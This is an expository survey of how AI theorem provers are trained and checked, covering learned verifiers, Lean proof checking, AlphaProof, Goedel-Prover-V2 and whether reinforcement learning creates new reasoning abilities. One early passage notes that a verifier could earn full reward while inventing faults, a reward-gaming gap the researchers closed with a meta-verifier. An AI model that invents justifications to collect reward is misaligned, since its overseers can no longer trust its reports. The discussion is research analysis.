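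Shao and colleagues therefore trained the grader, which is called the *verifier*. It is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the proof's faults and gives a score. For training data, they started with 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound with minor gaps, and 0 means fatally flawed. During RL, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's.

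Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if it invented the fault. So experts also scored the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed equally accurate.

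The *generator* writes a proof and then assesses it. Leaving out a check on format, its reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0 if the generator scores it 1, and up to 0.24 if the generator scores it 0. Suppose that the verifier will score a proof either 1 or 0, and that the self-assessment is otherwise good. Then a self-score of 1 has a higher expected reward than a self-score of 0 only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. The abstention rule with c = 1 has the same threshold, but here a low self-score doesn't forfeit the reward for the proof itself.

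As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues produced these without any human labels. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used meta-verification to decide which reported faults were real. In spot checks, the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but this process would not catch errors that the verifier consistently misses.

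For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones using the faults it had found. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 assessments, up to a limit of 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but this is weaker evidence because the team's own verifier graded the proofs.

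NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* builds on this design with three roles: generating proofs, verifying them, and refining them in response to criticism. For SFT, the team collected 414,890 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than half of them verifications. For RL, they chose 9,597 problems that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts, so that rewards would vary. They kept the verifier's score as the reward and dropped the reward for honest self-assessment.

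On 30 development problems worth 210 points, the RL model finished with 180 points, the SFT model with 165 and the starting model with 162, although the SFT model led the RL model after the first round of search. In the first round of a joint search, the two trained models produced accepted proofs for 18 problems. Both models solved six of these, only the RL model solved another seven, and only the SFT model solved the remaining five. The full system officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

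### How learned verifiers fail

During the contest, the NVIDIA system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments, eight from each of two trained models, gave it full marks. The team later tested this and other rules on 300 mostly difficult proofs. They counted a proof as correct if a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 7 out of 7.

| Verifier | Full marks required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
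|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL model | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT model | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT models | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT models | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT models | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule makes sense for a search because accepting an incorrect proof stops the search on that problem, while a rejected correct proof remains available for refinement and may still be the final submission. However, the system rejects four out of five correct proofs.

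The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that the strict rule accepted. One of the other two lost a point for a minor omission. The other scored 0 because it relied on a symmetry that does not hold, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. Yet all 16 judgments gave that proof full marks, as did eight more from the starting model. If the 16 judgments had been independent coin tosses, they would all have come out in the proof's favor about once in 65,000 times. Repeated judgments from related models therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

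Models from different companies can make the same errors. Near the end of the contest, NVIDIA's verifiers estimated the system's score at about 32 points, and the outside jury later gave nearly the same figure, but the official graders awarded 30. The whole difference came from the third and sixth problems, where the graders gave one point each and both groups of models gave more. The jury that supplied the 1.1 percent figure thus misses some of the same errors as the verifiers it was checking, so the true rate of false acceptance could be higher.

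## Formal proofs from a proof checker

NVIDIA's verifiers gave full marks 24 times to a proof whose conclusion was false. A proof checker avoids that kind of mistake by applying fixed rules of logic to every step rather than judging whether the argument is convincing. But somebody has to write the proof in a formal language, which usually takes far more work than writing it in ordinary mathematical prose.

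### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  omega
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions, theorems and tools. `ℕ` stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, and `∃` means "there is". `hm` and `hn` are the assumptions that m and n are each twice some whole number, and the conclusion to prove is that their sum is too. The lines after `by` are *tactics*, which are commands that simplify the goal until nothing is left to prove.

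| After this tactic | Assumptions available | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | m and n are even | m + n = 2c for some c |
| both `obtain` lines | m = 2a and n = 2b | m + n = 2c for some c |
| `use a + b` | m = 2a and n = 2b | m + n = 2(a + b) |
| `omega` | | nothing |

The `use` line proposes a value for c, and `omega`, a program for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, proves the remaining equation.

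Suppose a model writes `use a` instead. The remaining goal is m + n = 2a, which is true only when n is 0, so `omega` fails and Lean reports an error at that line. The error doesn't show whether the theorem is true. The model could also write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean would then process the file with a warning, but the theorem would still have no proof.

Tactics are a convenience for whoever writes the proof. What Lean finally checks is a *proof term*, a single object that contains the whole argument. Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof as an object of that type. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, their paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. The claim is that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P. One proof term for it is

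`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

The proof term for "P and Q implies Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The tactics `intro P Q h; simp [h]` build a term for the same claim automatically. For the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, the term is a function that takes m, n and the evidence that m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b. It returns a + b with a proof that m + n is twice that sum.

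The *kernel*, a small part of Lean that readers have to trust, checks that the term has the type the statement requires. The survey *From Solvers to Research* points out that tactics can therefore be untrusted programs. For example, `omega` is fairly complicated and might contain a bug, but if a bug produced a faulty term, the kernel would reject the proof.

Evaluators take precautions beyond running the proof checker. *ProofEvolve* (2026), a paper on proof search, counts a theorem as solved only if the final statement matches the benchmark's, no placeholders remain, the kernel accepts the proof, and a further check finds no unauthorised axioms.

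### What the reward covers

Because the kernel checks every step, only a complete proof earns the reward. Guessing the right answer to the 2025 USAMO problem about k would not be enough. A Lean proof would have to show that the expression is a whole number for every even k and every n, and the kernel would reject a proof that left out even one case.

Training set-ups can still score a correct proof as a failure. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) penalized proofs that ran out of time as much as proofs with errors. This is slightly unfair to slow proofs, but it doesn't reward invalid ones.

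The reward from the proof checker depends only on whether the proof is valid. A clumsy 40-line proof of the theorem about even numbers would earn the same reward as the one above, and so would a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Developers who want to reward other qualities have to add them to the reward. AlphaProof, for example, has a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. Two parts of four tactics each therefore score −4, while parts of one and seven tactics score −7, although both proofs have eight tactics after the split. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty.

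A proof's length is easy to measure, and short proofs can be useful. According to the survey, the main library of Metamath, an older formal system, accepted 23 proofs from OpenAI's early prover GPT-f that were shorter than the existing ones. But a short proof can give little insight, and the theorem may not interest anyone. Hubert and colleagues describe mathematical taste, interestingness and beauty as an open research question.

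### OpenAI's statement curriculum

Mathematics with a proof checker resembles Go in that both have exact rules for deciding success. RL systems had already beaten the best human players at Go, but *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives two differences as reasons to doubt that the same methods would work unchanged in mathematics.

The first is that the set of possible steps is infinite. A Go player chooses among a few hundred points at most, but the `use` tactic can take any expression at all. An example from OpenAI is a competition problem that asks for a proof that

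[(n + 2)! − (n + 1)!] / n!

is a perfect square for every whole number n from 9 upwards, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The model's proof begins with `use n + 1`, which proposes n + 1 as the square root. This is right, because the expression equals (n + 2)(n + 1) − (n + 1), or (n + 1)². A language model can make such proposals because it generates text and doesn't have to choose from a list. At that point n + 1 is only an idea, and the rest of the proof supplies the grounds for it.

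The second difference is that a theorem prover has no opponent. A Go program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of equal strength, so its games get harder as it improves. A theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the prover, and if the theorem is far too hard, every attempt fails and the prover has no successes to learn from.

Polu and colleagues replaced the opponent with a *statement curriculum*, a collection of formal statements of varying difficulty, with or without proofs. They used about 25,000 statements from Lean's library, which already had human proofs. They also used two sets without proofs, one of 5,600 inequalities that a program generated at 56 difficulty settings and one of 327 competition exercises that they formalised by hand. They began with a 774-million-parameter model fine-tuned on human proofs and ran eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the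 model suggested tactics, a search program tried them in Lean, and the team retrained the model on the proofs that worked.

The inequality results are the clearest evidence that easier problems prepared the model for harder ones. The loop proved six of the 800 statements at the greatest depth, although the model had never been given a proof of a statement that deep. The same number of rounds of search without retraining proved none.

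The project's best-known result is a rise from 29.3 to 41.2 percent on the validation half of miniF2F, the benchmark of competition problems, with eight attempts per problem.

| Model, eight attempts per problem | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's model before the eight rounds | 35.5% | 31.1% |
| After eight rounds on library statements | 38.3% | 33.0% |
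| After eight rounds on the full curriculum | 41.2% | 34.5% |

About half of the rise on the validation problems came before the eight rounds began. By then, OpenAI's model had new pretraining, a larger search and a learned estimate of how long the rest of a proof would be. The rounds added 5.7 points on the validation problems and 3.4 on the test problems. The model from before the rounds also reached 41.2 percent when given 64 attempts per problem, so extra attempts could raise the score as much as the extra training did.

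Polu and colleagues thought their models' main weakness was that they couldn't chain more than two or three substantial steps. They also thought further progress might come from producing statements automatically, including by machine translation from ordinary mathematical language.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof relies on that kind of translation. Its developers measured computing in TPU days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

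| Stage | Material | TPU days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | not given |
| SFT | 300,000 steps from human proofs | about 10 |
| Autoformalization | 1 million problems, giving 80 million formal statements | about 100,000 |
| Main RL | attempts to prove or disprove those statements | about 80,000 |
| RL on variants | hundreds of thousands of variants of one problem | up to about 500 per problem |

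During pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter network learned to predict text, passing over the data about 50 times. Hubert and colleagues removed all Lean code from this data to keep out the benchmarks' formal proofs. The network could still learn general patterns of mathematics and programming at this stage, but not how to write Lean.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example paired a proof state (the assumptions and the remaining goal) with the tactic a human author used next. The network learned Lean's syntax from these examples. It also learned to estimate how many steps remained, and the later search used this estimate.

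**Autoformalization.** Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean, and the team fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on these translations and on generated explanations of them. To improve the translator, the team had it retranslate problems that already had a correct formal version, then trained it on the new translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the correct ones. A panel of Lean experts judged that, by the time of the 2024 olympiad, the system translated 60 percent of a sample of 50 olympiad problems correctly on the first try. The prover can still learn from proving or disproving a mistranslated problem, since it is a definite formal statement, so the high error rate is less of a problem for training.

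During main RL, a program chose problems for the prover either to prove or to disprove. It favoured new problems and those the prover solved only some of the time over those it always or never solved. The chosen problems got harder as the prover improved, so they partly served the purpose that an opponent serves in Go.

The prover searches a tree in which each branch is a tactic. From a proof state s, it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

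Q(s, a) + c π(a | s) √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

This is slightly simplified. π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to tactic a from s, N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a from s. The factor c controls how much the search explores. Q(s, a) is γᵀ⁻¹, where T is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1.

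Suppose γ is 0.9, c is 1 and the search has tried tactics from s 100 times. One tactic has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an estimated five steps left, so its score is 0.656 + 0.074 = 0.73. Another has a probability of 0.2, four tries and an estimated ten steps left. Its score is 0.387 + 0.4 = 0.79, so the search tries it next although it looks less promising. As its tries accumulate, the second term of its score shrinks, and the search returns to the first tactic unless the estimated number of steps left has fallen.

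The network then learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted, and the team discarded failed attempts. To train the network to choose tactics, the team used the same cross-entropy loss as in SFT, with 90 percent of the examples from AlphaProof's own successes and 10 percent from human proofs. The paper calls this RL, but the tactic training closely resembles expert iteration.

When a problem remained unsolved, Gemini and some simpler programs generated variants of it, such as simplifications, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on these variants and the original problem with the same kind of RL, so the variants in effect served as a curriculum for that one theorem.

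Hubert and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, on 258 past IMO problems, and on 189 problems from PutnamBench, a benchmark based on the Putnam competition.

| Method and average computing per problem | miniF2F test | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| RL on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
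| RL on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The main RL stage improved the model greatly. The paper plots steady gains from the SFT model onwards, and the final version solved about 30 percent of the IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, a level earlier versions didn't reach even with vastly more steps. But these measurements start from the SFT model, so they can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the human proofs.

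The benefit of training on variants is harder to judge because it used 1,000 times as much computing as the 12-hour search. It added about 15 percentage points over that search, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. If search had kept improving at that rate, most of the gain would have come without variants. But search often has diminishing returns, and Hubert and colleagues argue that the variants led to proofs that more search alone would not have found.

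AlphaProof solved only 20.3 percent of the IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6 percent in algebra and 75.7 percent in number theory. The autoformalizer was also weakest in combinatorics, with a success rate of 33.3 percent. A shortage of good training statements may partly explain AlphaProof's weaker results there, though olympiad combinatorics may also be harder for other reasons.

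Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof after testing it on that year's IMO. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini, a general model, suggested 500 candidate answers for each. In short searches, AlphaProof disproved 99 percent of the wrong candidates for the first problem, 98 percent for the second and 7 percent for the sixth. It then proved the correct answer to each of these three problems after two or three days of RL on variants of that problem.

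Only five human contestants solved the sixth problem, the hardest in the competition. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. The comparison was not on equal terms, because human contestants have nine hours over two days, but the proofs were sound. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave AlphaProof's three solutions full marks.

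### Goedel-Prover-V2

AlphaProof's training is beyond the budget of most research groups. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) got strong results from open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. These models reason in ordinary language, then write a whole proof at once, without tree search.

The team first fine-tuned two Qwen models on proofs collected from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They then ran expert iteration, fine-tuning on the proofs that Lean accepted. To supply problems of suitable difficulty, they used a Lean command that extracts the unfinished goals from a failed proof. Each goal became a new, usually easier problem. They added each goal's negation too, because a goal taken from a failed proof may be false. They also asked a language model for simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones.

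People checked a sample of unsolved problems in an earlier dataset and found that more than 80 percent had been mistranslated into Lean. The team's new translator translated 228 of 300 test problems correctly, compared with 161 for an existing one.

*Self-correction* uses information from Lean that the reward leaves out. The failed proof with `use a` would get a reward of 0, just as nonsense would. But Lean's error report shows which tactic failed and what it couldn't prove, from which a model can infer that the proposed number needs changing. After a failed attempt, Goedel-Prover-V2 receives the error report with its earlier work and writes a revised proof. With 32 attempts per problem, allowing two revisions for each raised the larger model's score on miniF2F from 88.1 to 90.4 percent. On PutnamBench, it solved 57 problems instead of 43.

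The error reports are important to this result, since performance dropped markedly when the team removed them but still allowed revisions. With 32 attempts per problem, up to five revisions each, and room for longer reasoning, the model solved 92.7 percent of miniF2F. This took at most 192 proofs per problem and slightly beat the 92.2 percent it solved with 8,192 separate attempts.

The RL stage divided its inputs equally between writing new proofs and correcting failed ones. It used only problems that the model solved sometimes, but no more than 75 percent of the time, and had no KL penalty. More RL kept raising the success rate for single attempts. However, the team had noticed that the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts tended to fall late in both SFT and RL. They interpreted this as a loss of variety.

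Their remedy was *model averaging*. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the model before a stage of training and θ for those afterwards, the averaged model has the parameters

wθ₀ + (1 − w)θ,

where w is between 0 and 1. Giving the earlier model more weight lowered the success rate for single attempts. The success rate over 32 attempts first rose and then fell, so an intermediate weight was best.

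The earlier example with five approaches shows how this can happen. Suppose RL has raised the accepted share to 99 percent, and approach C is now 180 times as likely as E. In an idealised model with one adjustable score per approach, averaging these scores equally with the base model's lowers the accepted share to about 82 percent but raises E's share from 0.5 to 3.4 percent. The chance that E appears at least once in 32 attempts rises from 16 to 67 percent, which would help on any problem where only a rare approach works. A real network's parameters don't correspond to approaches so neatly, so the calculation only shows that the trade-off is possible.

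### How much SFT and RL contribute

The gains from RL differ greatly between provers. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports miniF2F results for each stage of training. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the base model solved 39.2 percent (with three worked examples in its prompt), the SFT model 53.3 percent and the RL model 54.9 percent, so SFT added about 14 points and RL less than 2. The RL model's lead was somewhat bigger with a tree search and a larger budget, where it solved 62.7 percent and the SFT model 59.0 percent.

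Zhang, Wang and colleagues called the gain from RL in this prover marginal. They suspected provers lacked habits that help language models benefit from RL, such as checking their work and abandoning failing approaches. They fine-tuned two existing provers on more proofs and on examples of mistakes being found and corrected, then applied RL with Lean's proof check as the reward. With 32 attempts per problem, one prover finished 6.6 points above DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's RL model, and the other reached 59.8 percent, 2.2 points above its own starting point. The gains come from both the additional SFT and RL, so they don't show how much RL contributed.

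Scale probably explains much of the contrast with AlphaProof, which used about 8,000 times as much compute for its main RL stage as for SFT and had 80 million statements to practise on.

Comparing SFT with RL is also difficult because the demonstrations used for SFT have often passed a proof checker too. Goedel-Prover-V2's fine-tuning data consisted largely of generated proofs that Lean had accepted, and its first examples came from a prover already trained with RL. A gain credited to SFT in such a system may owe as much to the proof checker as to imitation. AlphaProof's SFT stage is closer to pure imitation because it used only human proofs, although Lean had also checked those before they entered the library.

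### Where provers stand in 2026

Provers have improved quickly on PutnamBench, which has more than 600 problems. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* was among the strongest open provers with 47 solved. That summer, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 331, probably with a much larger budget. In January 2026, the company Logical Intelligence claimed that its system Aleph "solves PutnamBench", in a post that *h1* (2026) cites. The budgets behind these results differ widely, but if the company's claim is roughly right, the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the best systems any more.

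Part of the improvement comes from general models that work out an argument informally before it is formalised. In one experiment from *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, the general model DeepSeek-V3 broke each problem into smaller goals, and a 7-billion-parameter prover tried to prove them in Lean. Together they solved 90.2 percent of miniF2F's validation problems, nearly as many as the 671-billion-parameter specialist prover, which solved 91.0 percent.

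This division of labour makes sense because general models have been much better at informal mathematics than at Lean. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved every problem in miniF2F in ordinary language, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could formally prove only half of them in 32 attempts. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, since a correct final answer is easier to produce than a full proof. In the combined approach, a mistake in the informal plan wastes time but can't make a false theorem pass, because Lean still checks every step.

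More recent systems often work as *agents*. *AIProver* (2026) defines an agent as a language model together with a *harness*, the software that runs the model's proposed actions and manages its tools and memory. *AIProver* improves both by adjusting the harness to the current model and then training the model inside it. The agent's task is to translate whole pieces of research mathematics, including the proofs, into Lean.

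Research mathematics also requires material that the library may not contain. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced mathematics, gives agents a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proofs. They may search Mathlib and test code, but must build any missing theory themselves. If an agent gives up before using 10 percent of its budget, the software sends it a message that it hasn't worked hard enough and that missing lemmas are no reason to stop. Olympiad problems require much less new theory, since they rely on a fixed and well-covered set of concepts.

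*From Solvers to Research* treats competition theorems, additions to existing libraries, large formalisation projects and claims of new results as different achievements. Proving competition theorems well doesn't show that a system can do the others, which may require choosing definitions, coordinating many files and recognising a result worth proving.

Provers can also improve without further training. The language models in *ProofEvolve* keep the same parameters throughout the search and across theorems, while Lean supplies the current goals, reports errors and checks the final proof. The models have already had a lot of training, though, quite possibly including RL.

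## Whether reward creates new abilities or selects existing ones

RL made AlphaProof and other provers better at finding proofs, but researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to write solutions that its base model could already write. On this view, the base model limits what RL can reach. They were challenging a widespread belief that RL lets language models discover new ways of reasoning, much as it let game-playing programs discover new strategies.

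If RL only selects existing abilities, the content of a formal proof comes from pretraining and any demonstrations, and reward adds reliability. Anyone with the base model and a proof checker could have found the same proof by sampling enough times. If RL also creates abilities, it can lead to proofs that no practical amount of sampling from the base model would find. The limit has to be a practical one because, as Yue and colleagues concede, even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution.

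### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose that a base model solves every problem with probability 0.05. An RL model solves 60 percent of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

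| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

The RL model is far better if only the first answer is read, but if a checker picks out the correct attempts, the base model is better from 18 attempts onwards. If RL only selects among existing abilities, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. Overtaking the RL model would mean that RL has also left it unable to solve some problems the base model can solve.

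To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the chance that k attempts picked from the n include a correct one. With one correct attempt out of 128, the estimate is 0.8 percent for k = 1, 50 percent for k = 64 and 100 percent for k = 128. Yue and colleagues generally set n to the largest k on each curve, so at the far end of a curve one correct answer counts as much as a hundred.

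### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RL to give correct final answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, the RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for questions about images, although the starting models in those comparisons already had some fine-tuning.

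They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it on competition problems it had not seen in training.

| RL steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, including 19 that the model it started from had also solved.

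Base models overtake RL-trained models less universally than Yue and colleagues suggest. When they compared six RL algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on the MATH500 benchmark at 256 attempts, scoring 96.4 to 97.4 percent against its 96.2. On the unseen competition problems, three of the six were slightly ahead. These margins are too small to suggest that RL gave the models much new ability.

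By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. This fits the difference between the objectives of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Average scores can hide which problems a model gains and loses. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models problem by problem, with up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at some puzzles. It counts a problem as gained if only the RL model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

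| RL model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses exceeded gains in all eight of their comparisons. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail in all 8,192 about 37 percent of the time, so even a model compared with itself would show both. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 48 against 175.

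The individual puzzles show both effects. On a hard graph-colouring task, RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12 to 96 percent, and both the base model and the RL model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the RL model scored 28 percent with one attempt and the base model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the RL model scored 30 percent and the base model 40 percent.

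Wu and colleagues also trained one Qwen base model on the same dataset, once with SFT and once with RL. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model matched or beat the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the RL model fell below it on four. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2 percent of problems, the SFT model 66.9 percent and the RL model 55.1 percent. With only one attempt, the RL model solved more of Minerva than the SFT model, 40.8 percent against 36.0 percent. Further training therefore does not always reduce the share of problems a model can solve when it has many attempts.

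### Lucky guesses

These comparisons mostly check final answers, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would have a 64 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly get it in 8,192. Models don't guess so evenly, but a model whose answers vary more has more chances to guess correctly. Wu and colleagues found that RL made final answers less varied in every model and benchmark they compared, so some of the problems a model no longer solves after RL may be ones it had solved only by guessing.

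Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Of the 25 hardest problems that the base model had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. Their programming results are also less open to this objection, since a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

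However, one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct contains errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model's last equation, 900 = 1119 − 3X, and its answer, 73, are both right. But the model got 1119 from 1924 − 805 when the correct subtraction is 2024 − 905, so two errors of 100 cancelled out. A reader might reasonably accept the solution because the method is sound, but a proof checker would reject it.

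### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) claim in *ProRL* that RL can extend a model's range if training continues long enough. According to Wu and colleagues' account of the argument, base models overtake RL-trained ones mainly in subjects the base models already know well, and RL has more to add in other subjects.

ProRL includes a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, which could let training move much further from the original model. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the ideal target multiplied an approach's odds by at most e², or about 7.4. If the trained model becomes the new reference, the next round can multiply the odds by up to that much again. If the checker accepts only one approach, and that approach starts with a probability of one in a million, it could become more likely than not after seven rounds, since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. Training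 would still have to sample the approach before it could reward it.

The retest by Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, gives the claim some support. Of the 48 problems that ProRL v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. Gains made up 3.6 percent of its successes there, compared with 0.7 percent in mathematics. On a few puzzles, the earlier ProRL v1 kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. But v2 also lost 113 problems outside mathematics. In another run from Wu and colleagues, which used a different RL method, gains on an olympiad benchmark fell from 13 to 5 and losses rose from 22 to 61 as training went from step 30 to step 300.

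ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a base model. Some of its abilities probably came from the RL that produced DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison can't show what pretraining alone would have supplied.

### New combinations of old skills

A model may be able to do every step of a task but not combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that tests whether RL can help. They first taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). For example, if g doubles every letter and f reverses the string, the combination turns "abc" into "ccbbaa". RL helped the models learn combinations they had not seen, and the skill of combining carried over to new settings.

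This reply matters more for proofs than for short answers because proofs combine many steps. Suppose a proof needs 40 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.5. A complete proof then appears about once in a trillion attempts. If RL on shorter proofs raises the probability per step to 0.9, a complete proof appears about once in 68 attempts. So by making familiar steps more likely, RL can create the ability to write whole proofs that nobody would have sampled from the model before. Something like this may have happened in OpenAI's inequality experiment, where repeated training led to proofs at a depth that search without retraining never reached.

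Later experiments suggest that RL needs some initial ability to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of small algebra problems, where each part uses the result of the one before. When SFT included some chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without them, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do the separate parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which used chains of four string functions, RL alone stayed below 3 percent accuracy, which is unsurprising when correct attempts are so rare. After a supervised warm-up on combinations, models reached about 40 percent on one version of the task and 48 percent on another. RL then raised these scores to about 50 and 61 percent.

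The outcome also depends on what the training rewards. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned two mathematical skills separately through RL, often scoring above 69 percent on each, but mostly failed when a problem needed both. Their accuracy generally stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. By contrast, *Composition-RL* (2026) rewarded models for solving two linked problems, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three linked problems from 40.3 to 69.4 percent. These figures are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the original model would have caught up if given more attempts at each problem.

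In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined the form of solutions as well as the success rate on Countdown, a task where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with a structure they had not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones. Pass@k gives the same credit for any correct expression, so it would not show this kind of progress.

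### A test with a proof checker

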